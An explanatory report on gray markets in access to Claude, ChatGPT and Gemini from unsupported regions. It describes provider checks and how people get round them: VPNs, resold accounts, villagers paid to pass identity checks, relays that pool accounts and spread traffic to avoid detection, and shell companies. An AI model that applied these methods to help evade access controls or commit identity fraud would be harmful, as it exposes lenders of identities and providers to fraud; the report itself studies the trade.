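# Gray Markets in AI Accounts and API Access, and What They Mean for Tiered Access

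## Who is shut out, and the checks that enforce it

A gray market is trade in access to a service without the provider's authorization, whether or not the trade is legal. Gray markets in AI have grown up around the models of three American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each company's terms forbid use of its models in certain places, called unsupported regions, which for all three include China, Russia and Iran. Many people there use the models anyway by disguising their location with software, buying or sharing accounts, or going through resellers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market that operates in public, with Chinese customers who include university professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists.

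*Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans that the Chinese technology site TMTPost published in October 2026, describes one such user. He had kept a Claude account for more than a year, knowing that Anthropic does not serve mainland China. At first he dared to write to the model only in English, but he later grew bolder and switched to Chinese. Anthropic then closed the account, saying its system had judged him to be under 18. He wrote online that he could have accepted a ban for being Chinese as a natural death, but that this was a sudden one.

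Customers reach these models either through a chat window, often on a flat monthly subscription, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model. Providers meter and price API use in tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of one. Each API request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer account to bill but does not directly identify who wrote the request.

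### Four barriers

A person in one of these countries faces four obstacles to using an American model. Different parties impose them, and removing one leaves the others in place.

Each provider decides where to do business and publishes a region list of the places where its service is available. OpenAI publishes no list of excluded places, so a country's absence from the API list is the only sign that OpenAI does not support it. OpenAI has a separate list for its chat product, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. Google has a list for the Gemini API, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* covers Claude. Belarus, China, Cuba, Hong Kong, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria were missing from Anthropic's list in April 2026 and from the OpenAI and Google lists in June. The companies differ on other countries. OpenAI and Google serve Libya, Sudan and Yemen, but Anthropic does not. Only Google offers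 its API in Venezuela, and only OpenAI serves Afghanistan.

Sanctions and export laws bind a company even if it wants to sell. The United States maintains a broad embargo on Iran, with exemptions for some software and services that people use to communicate. Its sanctions on Russia apply to particular banks, companies and sectors, so a provider may be barred from serving one customer in Moscow but not another. China is under no general embargo, although the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and dealings with listed firms. The companies' refusal to serve ordinary Chinese users therefore looks more like company policy than a legal requirement. According to TMTPost, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in February 2025 that a company could offer AI to China through an API for drug development or energy while restricting military uses. He would be unlikely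 to suggest this if the law already prohibited every sale.

The user's own government may also block the service. China filters foreign websites through the Great Firewall and regulates AI services at home. Rules its internet regulator published in July 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public. Qian notes that unregistered services are illegal, including those that resell Claude. Small operators mostly escape punishment, but the risk grows with the size of the business. She also judges that Beijing is not especially motivated at present to keep Chinese developers away from American models, and that Anthropic is more serious about keeping them out.

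Payment is the last obstacle. A person with a working connection may still have no card that the provider accepts. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, customers who pay with methods from outside its supported countries will lose access. Anthropic appears to have loosened this barrier without changing its region list. In October 2026, according to TMTPost, Claude's checkout page began to show UnionPay, the Chinese card network, along with China as a billing region. Some users hoped that Anthropic had decided to accept Chinese payments, and others joked that it was luring them in to ban them. The change may instead be meant for Chinese citizens who live in supported countries, since they also carry UnionPay cards.

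| Barrier | China | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region lists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Absent from all | Absent from all | Absent from all |
| Sanctions and export law | No general embargo; limits on chips and listed firms | Sanctions on many banks, firms and sectors | Broad US embargo with some exemptions |
| Blocking by the user's own state | Great Firewall; public AI services must register | State blocks many foreign platforms | State filters much of the foreign web |
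| Payments | Mainland cards and billing addresses often fail | Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in 2022 | Banks largely outside international card networks |

It helps to consider the rows separately because a single barrier can shut people out. Hong Kong residents hold ordinary international credit cards and live outside the Great Firewall, but the region lists alone exclude them. An Iranian faces all four barriers, and only one would go away if OpenAI changed its policy.

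People also turn to resellers because official prices are high. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unofficial API sellers, lists high prices as a cause of the trade, alongside payment barriers and regional restrictions. A student in a supported country looking for a lower price may buy from the same seller as a programmer in Shenzhen.

### What a provider can see

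Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* limits Claude.ai to users "physically located" in a supported place. No company can observe a user's physical location remotely, so each check relies on something that usually accompanies it.

The network check uses the IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Commercial databases match blocks of these addresses to countries. The provider observes the address of the last machine to pass the request along and infers that the customer is nearby. A VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, can make a customer in an unsupported country appear to be in a supported one. The check can also block legitimate customers who travel. OpenAI warns account holders from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while in an unsupported one, and that the error can persist after they return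 home.

Anthropic also requires a phone number from a supported location at login. Confirming the number shows that someone with access to it took part, and the country code shows where the number comes from. Neither establishes where the person lives. An engineer who moves from China to Canada and keeps only her Chinese number would appear from it to live in China.

Banks have to identify their customers, so a provider that accepts a payment card benefits from a check the bank has already done. The provider sees the bank's country and the billing address the customer typed, and Anthropic tells customers to make the two match. The provider infers that the cardholder is also the user, but families, employers and resellers all pay for accounts that other people use.

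Since September 2025, Anthropic has also restricted organizations based on who owns them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies whose ownership structure subjects them to control from a place where Claude is not available, wherever the companies themselves operate. The rule covers any business in which companies based in unsupported regions hold a stake of more than half, whether they hold it themselves or through other firms. If a Beijing firm owns 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns all of a London start-up, the start-up cannot use Claude, even though Britain and Singapore are both supported. The wording makes majority ownership one case of control among possible others, so a company with 45% of its shares held from an unsupported region could also be barred.

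Anthropic says that companies controlled by authoritarian states face legal duties to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these duties apply even when the companies operate abroad, regardless of what their employees want. A subsidiary could use Claude to build products that end up serving a foreign military, or for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic does not separate concerns about espionage from concerns about commercial rivalry. Its announcement mentions competition with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries alongside national security. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as firms the rule could affect.

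The rule caused alarm again a year later. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company published a new usage policy on October 8, 2026, effective November 12, and set out its regional rules in a separate document. Russian media took this for a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that organizations under Russian control would be blocked from using the chatbot, the API and Claude through cloud platforms. Telegram channels added that employees of Russian companies would lose Claude even if they worked abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the ownership rule had applied since the previous year.

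Ownership is harder to verify than a phone number. A business that goes through Anthropic's verification supplies its legal name, address and registration number. These show that the company exists and where it is incorporated, and a foreign subsidiary can supply them truthfully. Finding out who controls the company requires shareholder records, which may be held in several countries. Customers who use a cloud platform are a further step removed from Anthropic, because their account is with the cloud company. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relays allegations that Ant Financial and ByteDance kept access after the ban through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services, among other routes. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing more accounts. From November 20, 2026, OpenAI screens outside services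 that give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

The most demanding check is identity verification, also called "know your customer" (KYC) after the practice in banking. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026, and Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to go so far. The user photographs a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie for comparison. Photocopies, digital IDs and student cards do not count. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic keeps no copies but can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal.

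Most users never face this check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes it only in general terms. Users may be checked when they access "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The stated reasons are to prevent abuse, enforce the usage policy and comply with legal obligations. Location plainly plays a part too, though it is not among those reasons. An earlier version of the help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as a possible cause of a ban after verification. The newer version, which extends the check to businesses, drops that line and mentions only repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that a check can follow use from an unsupported region or unauthorized resale.

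A passport and a selfie establish a person's name, face and nationality, but not their residence, which is what the region list restricts. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected complaints from Russian citizens. One, a paying customer, said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa and lost his account as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport. Users with Russian papers in Georgia and Armenia, which are also supported, reported similar experiences. Anthropic's regional policy does not restrict nationality, and the company did not comment, so it is impossible to say whether the passport alone caused these closures or was only the deciding factor for accounts already under suspicion. The experience of Chinese citizens slightly favors the second explanation. Some passed with a Chinese passport and kept their access.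 One reported an approval on October 31, a second review on November 12 and then a closure. All of these reports come from users' own posts, and by mid-November Anthropic had not published the number of checks or closures.

Anthropic checks age separately, and it was the age check that caught the man in TMTPost's story. It uses another company, Yoti, which can estimate a person's age from a selfie without any document. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail, so the result doesn't identify the customer. The identity check matches a document to the person holding the phone at that moment, but someone else may use the account the next day.

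## VPNs, bought accounts and borrowed identities

A person in Shanghai who wants an account for herself can sign up through a VPN, have someone abroad set the account up, buy one ready-made, or share a subscription. For the provider, the main difference is whose details it holds. A user who registers under her own name through a VPN hides only her location, while one who buys a stranger's account also hides her identity.

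### Accounts in the user's own name

A user who connects through a VPN pays the VPN company on top of the provider's ordinary price, which is $20 a month for Claude Pro. The user also needs a phone number and a card that the provider accepts, so this route favors people who have lived abroad or have family there. Qian's article on cheap tokens ends with a note that she could still use Claude from mainland China over a VPN without triggering an identity check.

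Nobody outside the companies knows how many people do the same, and the companies can count only the users they detect. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and implies that some of the users counted there are in China. But Singapore is also a rich city with many technology firms and regional headquarters, so it would rank high even without VPN users.

Okta, which sells login systems to other businesses, examined the sign-up records of an AI video service in *Free tokens for sale* (2026). Its researchers judge it highly probable that people in China were getting around regional limits. The most common email domain belonged to a Chinese service, and several of the busiest VPNs were ones that Chinese internet users favor. Okta also attributes more than 105,000 of the sign-up attempts to likely bots, so the records may reflect bulk registration more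 than individual customers.

Such an account usually lasts until the provider closes it or asks for identification that the user cannot provide. According to TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026), the identity check excluded Chinese people without passports. Anthropic accepts national identity cards, but only from "most countries", and its help page does not list the exceptions. The Information's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (2026) describes the co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly after the company announced the check. He did not know whether the two events were connected. Over the weekend he switched to Codex, OpenAI's rival tool, which excluded the same places but did not ask for identification.

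VPN users in China also face risk from the state, which regulates VPNs tightly. In *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (2025), Qian found that customer reviews on Taobao, the country's largest shopping platform, were preoccupied with "stability" and "safety". Some sellers advertise access that needs no VPN at all.

A VPN can hide a user's location, but the provider still has her email address, her card and everything she has typed, as well as her name and face after an identity check. If she misuses the model, it can trace the requests to her. Sometimes it has her location too. *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of account bans on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a user whose three Claude accounts were still open in October 2026, although the notes Claude keeps about him recorded that he was in mainland China. It is unclear from one user's post whether Anthropic overlooked the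 notes or does not check them.

Friends and relatives abroad can also help, for instance by paying for the subscription. Outsiders cannot count these favors because they are not advertised or sold. There is more evidence of help from employers. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter said that Ant Financial, the Chinese payments group, gave its employees corporate Claude accounts. The employees reached them through an internal network connected to the group's Singapore entity, and presumably paid nothing.

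Until September 2025, Anthropic let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies use Claude, though it did not allow use inside China. In an arrangement like Ant's, Anthropic would probably see a business customer in Singapore, while only the employer would know which employee was using Claude and where. Employees tend to lose such accounts all at once, when the provider learns who controls the company or the employer withdraws access.

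### Bought and shared accounts

On June 26, 2026, WIRED published an investigation into how Chinese users get around Anthropic's regional limits. According to Huxiu's summary, WIRED found Claude accounts for sale on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and the messaging app Telegram, along with relays that forward customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic confirmed to WIRED that it uses constantly changing detection systems, including identity checks, and that it specifically looks for and acts against proxy networks that supply access to Claude.

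In 2025 Qian found one Claude seller on Taobao with more than 50,000 transactions. Many buyers were computing students, and some credited Claude with helping them pass courses or get into doctoral programs. Many sellers had spent years topping up game accounts and helping customers get around regional restrictions on other products. One shop had been on Taobao for 14 years and sold antivirus software alongside access to Gemini.

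Taobao interfered mainly with sales of ChatGPT, the only one of these products that Beijing had explicitly banned. In March 2025 sellers were still listing it as a book, priced at 1 to 10 yuan, and agreeing on the real price in a private chat. By late April the platform's keyword filters were catching these listings, but Claude and Gemini remained easy to find.

One seller charged 199 yuan a month, about $27, for a Claude Pro account with VPN service included. That was $7 more than Anthropic charged, but the buyer did not need to find a foreign card or phone number. The seller offered 27 combinations of plan, connection type and duration, the shortest lasting one day.

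Buyers have little protection, since they can hardly complain to a provider whose terms they have broken. An account may fail because the provider bans it or because the seller never had what he advertised. Okta's researchers contacted a vendor who wanted $40 in cryptocurrency for an account with the AI video service. He called it a "created" account, meaning one he had registered himself, and said it would last longer than one hacked from a real customer. He also promised that the free trial would turn into a paid membership. The offer was a ruse, and the vendor had already been expelled from a criminal forum after defrauding other customers.

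The provider sees what the buyer types and the network address she connects from, but the registration details belong to the seller or a third person, so if the provider investigates the account, it starts with the wrong person's name.

Taobao sellers charge less for an account shared by several users than for a private one, and friends can split the cost of an account without a seller. Qian's 2026 article describes sellers who divide a $200-a-month Claude plan among several customers and limit each customer's hourly use. With ten customers, each share would cost the seller $20 a month. Qian also found access to Claude Pro through a mirror site for 65 yuan (about $9) a month. A mirror site is a web page that imitates the provider's chat window and passes messages along, so the customer never holds an account. Relays use accounts in the same way on a larger scale.

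A ban on a shared account cuts off everyone who uses it, including people who did nothing unusual. The provider has one cardholder's details and a mix of messages from several strangers. It may suspect sharing from the volume of use, but it cannot reliably tell who wrote what. People who log in to the same chat account can also read one another's conversations.

### A market for verified people

In its June investigation, WIRED found Telegram listings for ready-made accounts that sellers described as already verified. If they were, they would get around Anthropic's identity check, which should have made bought accounts much less useful because a seller in Shenzhen cannot supply a stranger's passport and live face. The listings are good evidence of demand, but only a buyer or Anthropic could confirm whether the accounts had passed a check.

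Qian argues that each new control has led to a business in getting around it. The Great Firewall created a market for VPNs, and phone checks created one for foreign numbers. She expects identity checks to do the same, and describes how people could pass them by using AI to forge convincing documents and imitate a face on camera, or by paying a real person to take the check.

Forgery seems to be going less well than she suggested. SecurityLab's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026) reports that members of Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of AI-made documents and warn one another that the services selling them may collect customers' photographs. Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, analyzed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, for companies in many industries. In 86.2% of the cases, someone had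 presented a fake image or another imitation to the camera. These figures cover only failed attempts, and they are weak evidence about people hired to pass the checks with their own faces and identity cards, because those people aren't imitating anyone.

Qian writes that agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit residents to complete verification in person. This is the least supported claim in her article, and she attributes it in a footnote to "informal conversations and desk research". DeepLearning.AI's *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that the article as a whole relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and that some of its claims lack independent verification.

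In November 2026, a man posted on RedNote, a Chinese social network, that he had ridden a motorcycle some 1,500 kilometers from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to pass Claude's check so that he could resell the accounts. SecurityLab, citing the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id, found no independent confirmation that he completed any deals. It also cites the Hong Kong outlet HK01, which found accounts registered to Indonesians on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), depending on the plan. The sellers gave no guarantee against a later ban.

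Murti (2026), in *39 WNA Dideportasi dari Bali, Ada Pemburu Data KTP untuk Registrasi AI*, reports that Bali's Ngurah Rai immigration office deported 39 foreigners between November 16 and 20. Their offenses ranged from fictitious investment schemes to collecting data from residents' identity cards for AI registration. ifeng's *被Claude封号逼疯的中国人，已经飞去非洲农村收账号了* (2026), a humorous column on a Chinese news portal, says that the authorities detained the motorcyclist on suspicion of trading in citizens' identity data, deported him for activities that did not match his visa, and barred him from returning for five years. The two reports may concern the same man. Together they make it fairly certain that somebody went to Indonesia to collect identities for AI accounts, but neither establishes how many accounts resulted.

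The same column gives the only prices for the whole chain, and they come from sellers. A Claude Pro account that a villager has verified sells for $30 to $80. The higher prices include help with the connection and a repeat of the identity check if Anthropic asks for one. One seller said the villager gets at least 100 yuan, about $14. At that rate, a seller would lose money on a $30 account, because Anthropic's $20 subscription and the villager's $14 come to $34 before any air fare. Either the villagers get less than the seller claimed, or the cheapest accounts come from somewhere else.

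Because of the repeat check, the trade also depends on keeping in touch with the person who passed the first one. In September 2026, Persona announced a service that re-examines suspicious checks after completion, but it is unclear whether Anthropic uses it.

Africa is less well documented than Indonesia. The ifeng column describes collectors in villages without roads and a Burundian woman called Ella who had never heard of Claude, but she seems more like an illustration than someone the writer had met. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports a Russian business that uses the identity documents of people from other former Soviet states to pass Claude's checks.

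Qian's precedent for this is Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-created. Worldcoin promised a digital token to anyone who could prove they were a unique person, mainly by letting a device called an orb scan their irises. According to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), more than 1.7 million people had signed up by May 2023, most of them in the Global South. People in China could not sign up, but BlockBeats, a Chinese news site, reported that buyers there were paying as little as $30 for iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa.

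Qian calls this a documented precedent, with scans harvested in Cambodia and Kenya and sold for under $30, but the evidence is weaker than that. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that BlockBeats did not establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had registered with them. Worldcoin admitted to "a few hundred instances" of people accepting incentives to sign up for a verified ID that then went to someone else's app. The proven trade was therefore in verified IDs rather than scans, and the count came from a company with an interest in a low number.

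Worldcoin changed its sign-up process. It had already let the original holder reclaim an ID through a second scan, which makes buying an ID risky because the seller can take it back. The company still conceded that it could not fully prevent collusion. Claude's check has the same weakness, since it cannot show whether a person is passing it for someone else.

The practice extends beyond chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a messaging group that traded verified accounts for Outlier, a platform that pays people to do tasks used to train AI. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked the reporters, who were posing as a Spaniard, to open an account for him. In that market, people in a poorer country wanted to borrow identities from people in a richer one.

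### What the lenders of identities risk

A payment of $14 is about three weeks' average income in Burundi, where people earn a little over $200 a year, according to ifeng. In return, the seller gives up data she cannot replace, because a face, unlike a password, cannot be changed. For *I sold my iris; now what?*, Ferreira and do Carmo (2025) spoke to people who had handed over iris scans in São Paulo, where Worldcoin's successor operated shops, and changed their names to protect them. Those people had dealt with the project directly, whereas a villager in Sumatra deals with a stranger who resells her data.

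Anthropic's contract allows Persona to use the images only for verification and fraud prevention, and requires it to delete them eventually. The man who brought the phone is under no such contract and can photograph the same card and face. Qian warns that intermediaries could resell this material to people who open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes, leaving the person pictured to face the legal and reputational consequences. These are established forms of identity fraud, but Qian does not document a victim among people recruited for AI accounts.

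Anthropic's rules create a further risk for the villager. If the account's eventual user commits a crime with it, the company may disclose the verification records in response to a valid legal demand, and the passport on file will be hers. She would also struggle to contest a ban made in her name, because only someone logged in to the banned account can use Anthropic's appeal form, and the buyer has the password.

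## How relays turn pooled accounts into a service

Some bought accounts end up with a relay, a business that forwards its customers' requests through an account pool, which is a stock of accounts or keys. Customers therefore need no account, foreign card or VPN of their own. Chinese developers call such a business a transfer station, and Zhang and colleagues call it a shadow API. A relay combines dozens or hundreds of Claude accounts, according to 안's 2026 ZDNet Korea column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*.

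### The path of one request

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants Claude to find a fault in her program. She has paid a relay through WeChat or Alipay for a key that the relay issued and Anthropic would not recognize. Her coding tool sends her question, along with the parts of her code that the model needs, to the relay's server outside China. Encryption protects the request only as far as the relay, so the operator can read all of it. He also has her payment record, so he is the person in the chain most likely to know who she is. If she instead bought her access from a shop on Taobao, he may know only the shop. If the shop passes requests through its own server, the shop's owner can read them too.

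The relay picks an account from its pool and sends the request through it. Like the relay, Anthropic can read the text, but its records show a server, perhaps in Singapore, and the details of whoever registered the account. If that person was an Indonesian villager who passed the identity check for cash, Anthropic's records list the villager as the person asking about a software bug.

Claude's answer comes back by the same route. Anthropic charges the tokens to the pool account, while the relay counts them separately and deducts the cost from the developer's balance at its own price. Only the relay can match the two records. The developer cannot see which account the relay used or whether Claude wrote the answer. The relay can therefore sell access to one model while serving another, a practice called model substitution.

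Her next question may go out through a different account. By evening, her work may be spread across several accounts, each also carrying requests from strangers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account used to draft a scientific grant application. The account looked like a single user's, but it belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had written the application in about an hour. The registration details identified only the relay, so Anthropic had to learn about the applicant from what the applicant typed.

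The relay can also keep a copy of everything it forwards. In May 2026, Qian could not verify claims that operators were systematically selling these logs. In September, Anthropic said that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them to train its own models. According to Anthropic, intermediaries had logged and sold the conversations.

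### How a relay differs from a lawful aggregator

Many legitimate businesses also handle requests between developers and models. OpenRouter offers models from many companies through a single account, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Before studying relays, Zhang and colleagues compared them with these legitimate businesses on seven points to tell the two apart.

| Criterion | Documented channel | Relay |
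|---|---|---|
| Route to the model | Published | Undocumented |
| Key that reaches the provider | The customer's own | The intermediary's |
| Legal entity | A company that customers can verify | Typically an individual |
| Registration number | Listed in a business or internet registry | Rarely disclosed |
| Terms of service, guarantees and privacy policy | Present | Often absent |
| Regional limits | Sells only in authorized regions | Bypasses the limits |
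| Payment | Company invoices | Personal Alipay or WeChat accounts, or dollars |

A legitimate service can differ from the middle column on some rows. OpenRouter, for example, sells its own credit, so an ordinary customer's request does not use the customer's own key. Zhang and colleagues still leave it out of their study because it discloses where it sends requests. They count a service as a shadow API only if it gets around regional limits, sells access on its own keys or credit, and does not document its route. A programmer who forwards requests through her own server under her own key also falls outside the definition, even if she lives in Shanghai and is breaking the provider's terms.

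The researchers did not consider the quality of a service's answers when deciding whether to include it. If they had, their later finding that many relays give poor answers would have been a result of how they chose the services.

The researchers found 17 services that met the definition. Individuals who do not properly identify themselves run 15 of them, and only one has a valid company registration in China's internet filing system. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper, and customers with unused credit there would have had trouble finding anyone to ask for a refund.

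### The supply chain behind a relay

In the supply chain that Qian described in May 2026, a relay can buy phone numbers, cards and identities from specialists, most of whom never deal with one another directly. A relay that had to find these itself would be a large operation.

The top layer includes account merchants, who register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. SMS platforms supply the foreign phone numbers that sign-up requires, card merchants provide a way to pay foreign bills from inside China, and proxy network operators supply connections through other countries. The layer also includes forgers and recruiters who get accounts past identity checks. Some more technically skilled participants study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection has changed.

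안, who combines Qian's account with reporting by The Information, adds that account merchants reuse email addresses and identity details left over from earlier cryptocurrency and e-commerce ventures. Another kind of trader replaces banned accounts within 24 hours. A relay can therefore buy a supply of working accounts without knowing how they were produced.

The relay operator, in the middle of the chain, runs the server that customers connect to, takes their payments, and spreads their requests across accounts so that none attracts too much attention. The customers are individual developers, companies that use the relay for internal work, software makers that build the model into their own products, and secondary resellers, who buy access wholesale and sell it in smaller packages on Taobao.

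People who end up talking to a model through a relay may not know that a relay is involved. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that obtained Claude through Chinese resellers and used it to run invented personas on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 such personas, which had chatted with at least 25,000 people. The studio's target customers were in the United States.

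### Why the trade is hard to close

Qian argues that the chain can survive the loss of almost any part because hardly anyone runs all of it. A provider can close the accounts it detects, but the merchant who sold them, the company that rented out the phone numbers and the customers who paid for access remain ready to deal with the next relay. She estimates that a replacement can be running within hours.

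The suppliers of phone numbers, cards and borrowed identities do not depend on AI, because spammers, loan fraudsters and credit card thieves need these things too. If every relay closed, the suppliers would lose some business but would still be there to supply a new one.

Relays are also easy to rebuild. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied ran on open-source software, mainly one program and its offshoot. The software already manages keys, routes requests and supports resale, so finding accounts and customers matters more to a new operator than hiring engineers.

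Anthropic's experience partly supports Qian. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that served dozens of researchers in unsupported regions, and worked with partners to take down the relay networks the platform used. The operator regained access within days. Anthropic also says that Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities, relied on two main account pools and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts.

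But specialization also puts the people in the trade at risk, because an investigation of one relay can lead to others that buy from the same suppliers. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case had also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also linked the relay that produced the grant application to an account farm it had already banned, because the two shared infrastructure. The company says it now tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organization instead of banning accounts one at a time. This could disrupt the trade more than Qian's description suggests, at least where Anthropic, its partners or the police can reach the organization.

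Qian does not count how often relays close and reopen, so her estimate of a few hours is best read as describing what the suppliers make possible. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues studied closed, which suggests that individual relays can be fragile even if the trade as a whole is not.

### How large the market is

The most repeated figure comes from The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026. It describes one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, which is full of universities and technology companies. According to one occupant, six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models.

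Others who repeat the story tend to leave out that it came from an occupant. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) states as fact that about six tenants do this work. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that as many as six out of 30 companies do, citing the South Korean newspaper Chosun, which cited The Information. These accounts all repeat one person's remark about the neighbors. Even if the remark is accurate, the same share would not hold across China, because Haidian is where one would expect to find such businesses.

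The Information also estimated the number of sellers nationwide, which 안 reports as thousands to tens of thousands. This is a guess, as the wide range shows. IANS drops the lower end and reports only "tens of thousands". It is also unclear what counts as a seller. A student who resells a few keys on a second-hand marketplace and a relay with hundreds of accounts could each count as one, so even an accurate total would be a poor measure of how many people use the market or how much they spend.

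Zhang and colleagues provide firmer evidence about a smaller group. They examined papers accepted in 2024 by two leading conferences, ICLR and ACL, and found 2,113 with published code. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92, about 23%, used at least one relay. The researchers then searched for the same relays in other published code and eventually found 187 papers that had used them, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Most of the authors worked in places where access is restricted, such as China.

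The 23% comes from academics who published code containing the relay's address, so it cannot be applied to Chinese developers in general. But it does show that relays were a routine part of research well before The Information visited Haidian. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, so whoever supplies the trade can produce accounts in very large numbers.

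### The corporate route

A business can also get access through a foreign shell company. According to IANS, resellers have responded to tighter controls by creating shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or with Amazon Web Services, a cloud platform that also sells Claude. The provider then has a contract with a properly registered company that could plausibly use a lot of AI, and the ownership rule doesn't block access unless someone traces the company's owners.

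Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, set up its own relay through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The service sold access only to Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect conversations for training. The choice of products fits that explanation but does not prove it, since a relay could also sell only American models because its customers want them. 안, whose column repeats the allegation, discloses that he helps MiniMax sell in South Korea.

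Other Chinese companies want access for their own staff. On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was trying to close the loopholes they used, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). The newspaper described corporate accounts at Ant Financial and a different approach at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Five employees said ByteDance did not provide access itself but let engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses, OODA Loop reports. The engineers connected through VPNs. Some foreign subsidiaries used cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure, according to The Free Press Journal.

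Anthropic could use shareholder records to trace Ant's Singapore entity to its Chinese parent. In ByteDance's case, Anthropic would see an individual paying with her own card, and no ownership record would connect her to the employer that reimburses her. The expense scheme is therefore harder to detect from outside, but each engineer has to get her own account and bears the risk of losing it.

The Financial Times found that such practices break Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law, according to The Free Press Journal and Il Sole 24 Ore. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman describe a network of resellers that illegally sells access to China. The two judgments concern different conduct. A subsidiary that uses its real name may only be breaching a contract, while a reseller may use stolen cards or false identities, and one that serves the Chinese public without registering also breaks Chinese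 rules.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it was the only leading AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies even when they are incorporated elsewhere. If that is right, Ant's Singapore entity might be able to buy openly from one of Anthropic's rivals. Part of the corporate gray market in Claude exists because Anthropic restricts sales more broadly than its competitors do.

Some Chinese companies have their own reasons to keep Claude out. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* says that Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code and told them to delete all Claude models, after reports that the tool contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese AI lab. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, said the code was an experiment from March to counter account abuse.

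### Why Beijing mostly lets it happen

Chinese authorities seldom punish unregistered relays, and according to 안, who cites The Information, they have also largely tolerated Chinese AI companies' use of American models. 안 argues that Beijing had no reason to stop this because copying the models brought American abilities into China. Qian describes Chinese AI as short of capital, which suggests another motive. Cheap access to Claude helps university groups and small companies that cannot afford the official price, and it costs the Chinese state nothing.

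On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. China's commerce ministry responded the next day that companies all over the world, including American ones, use distillation, and that it would respond firmly if the United States used the issue to hold Chinese companies back.

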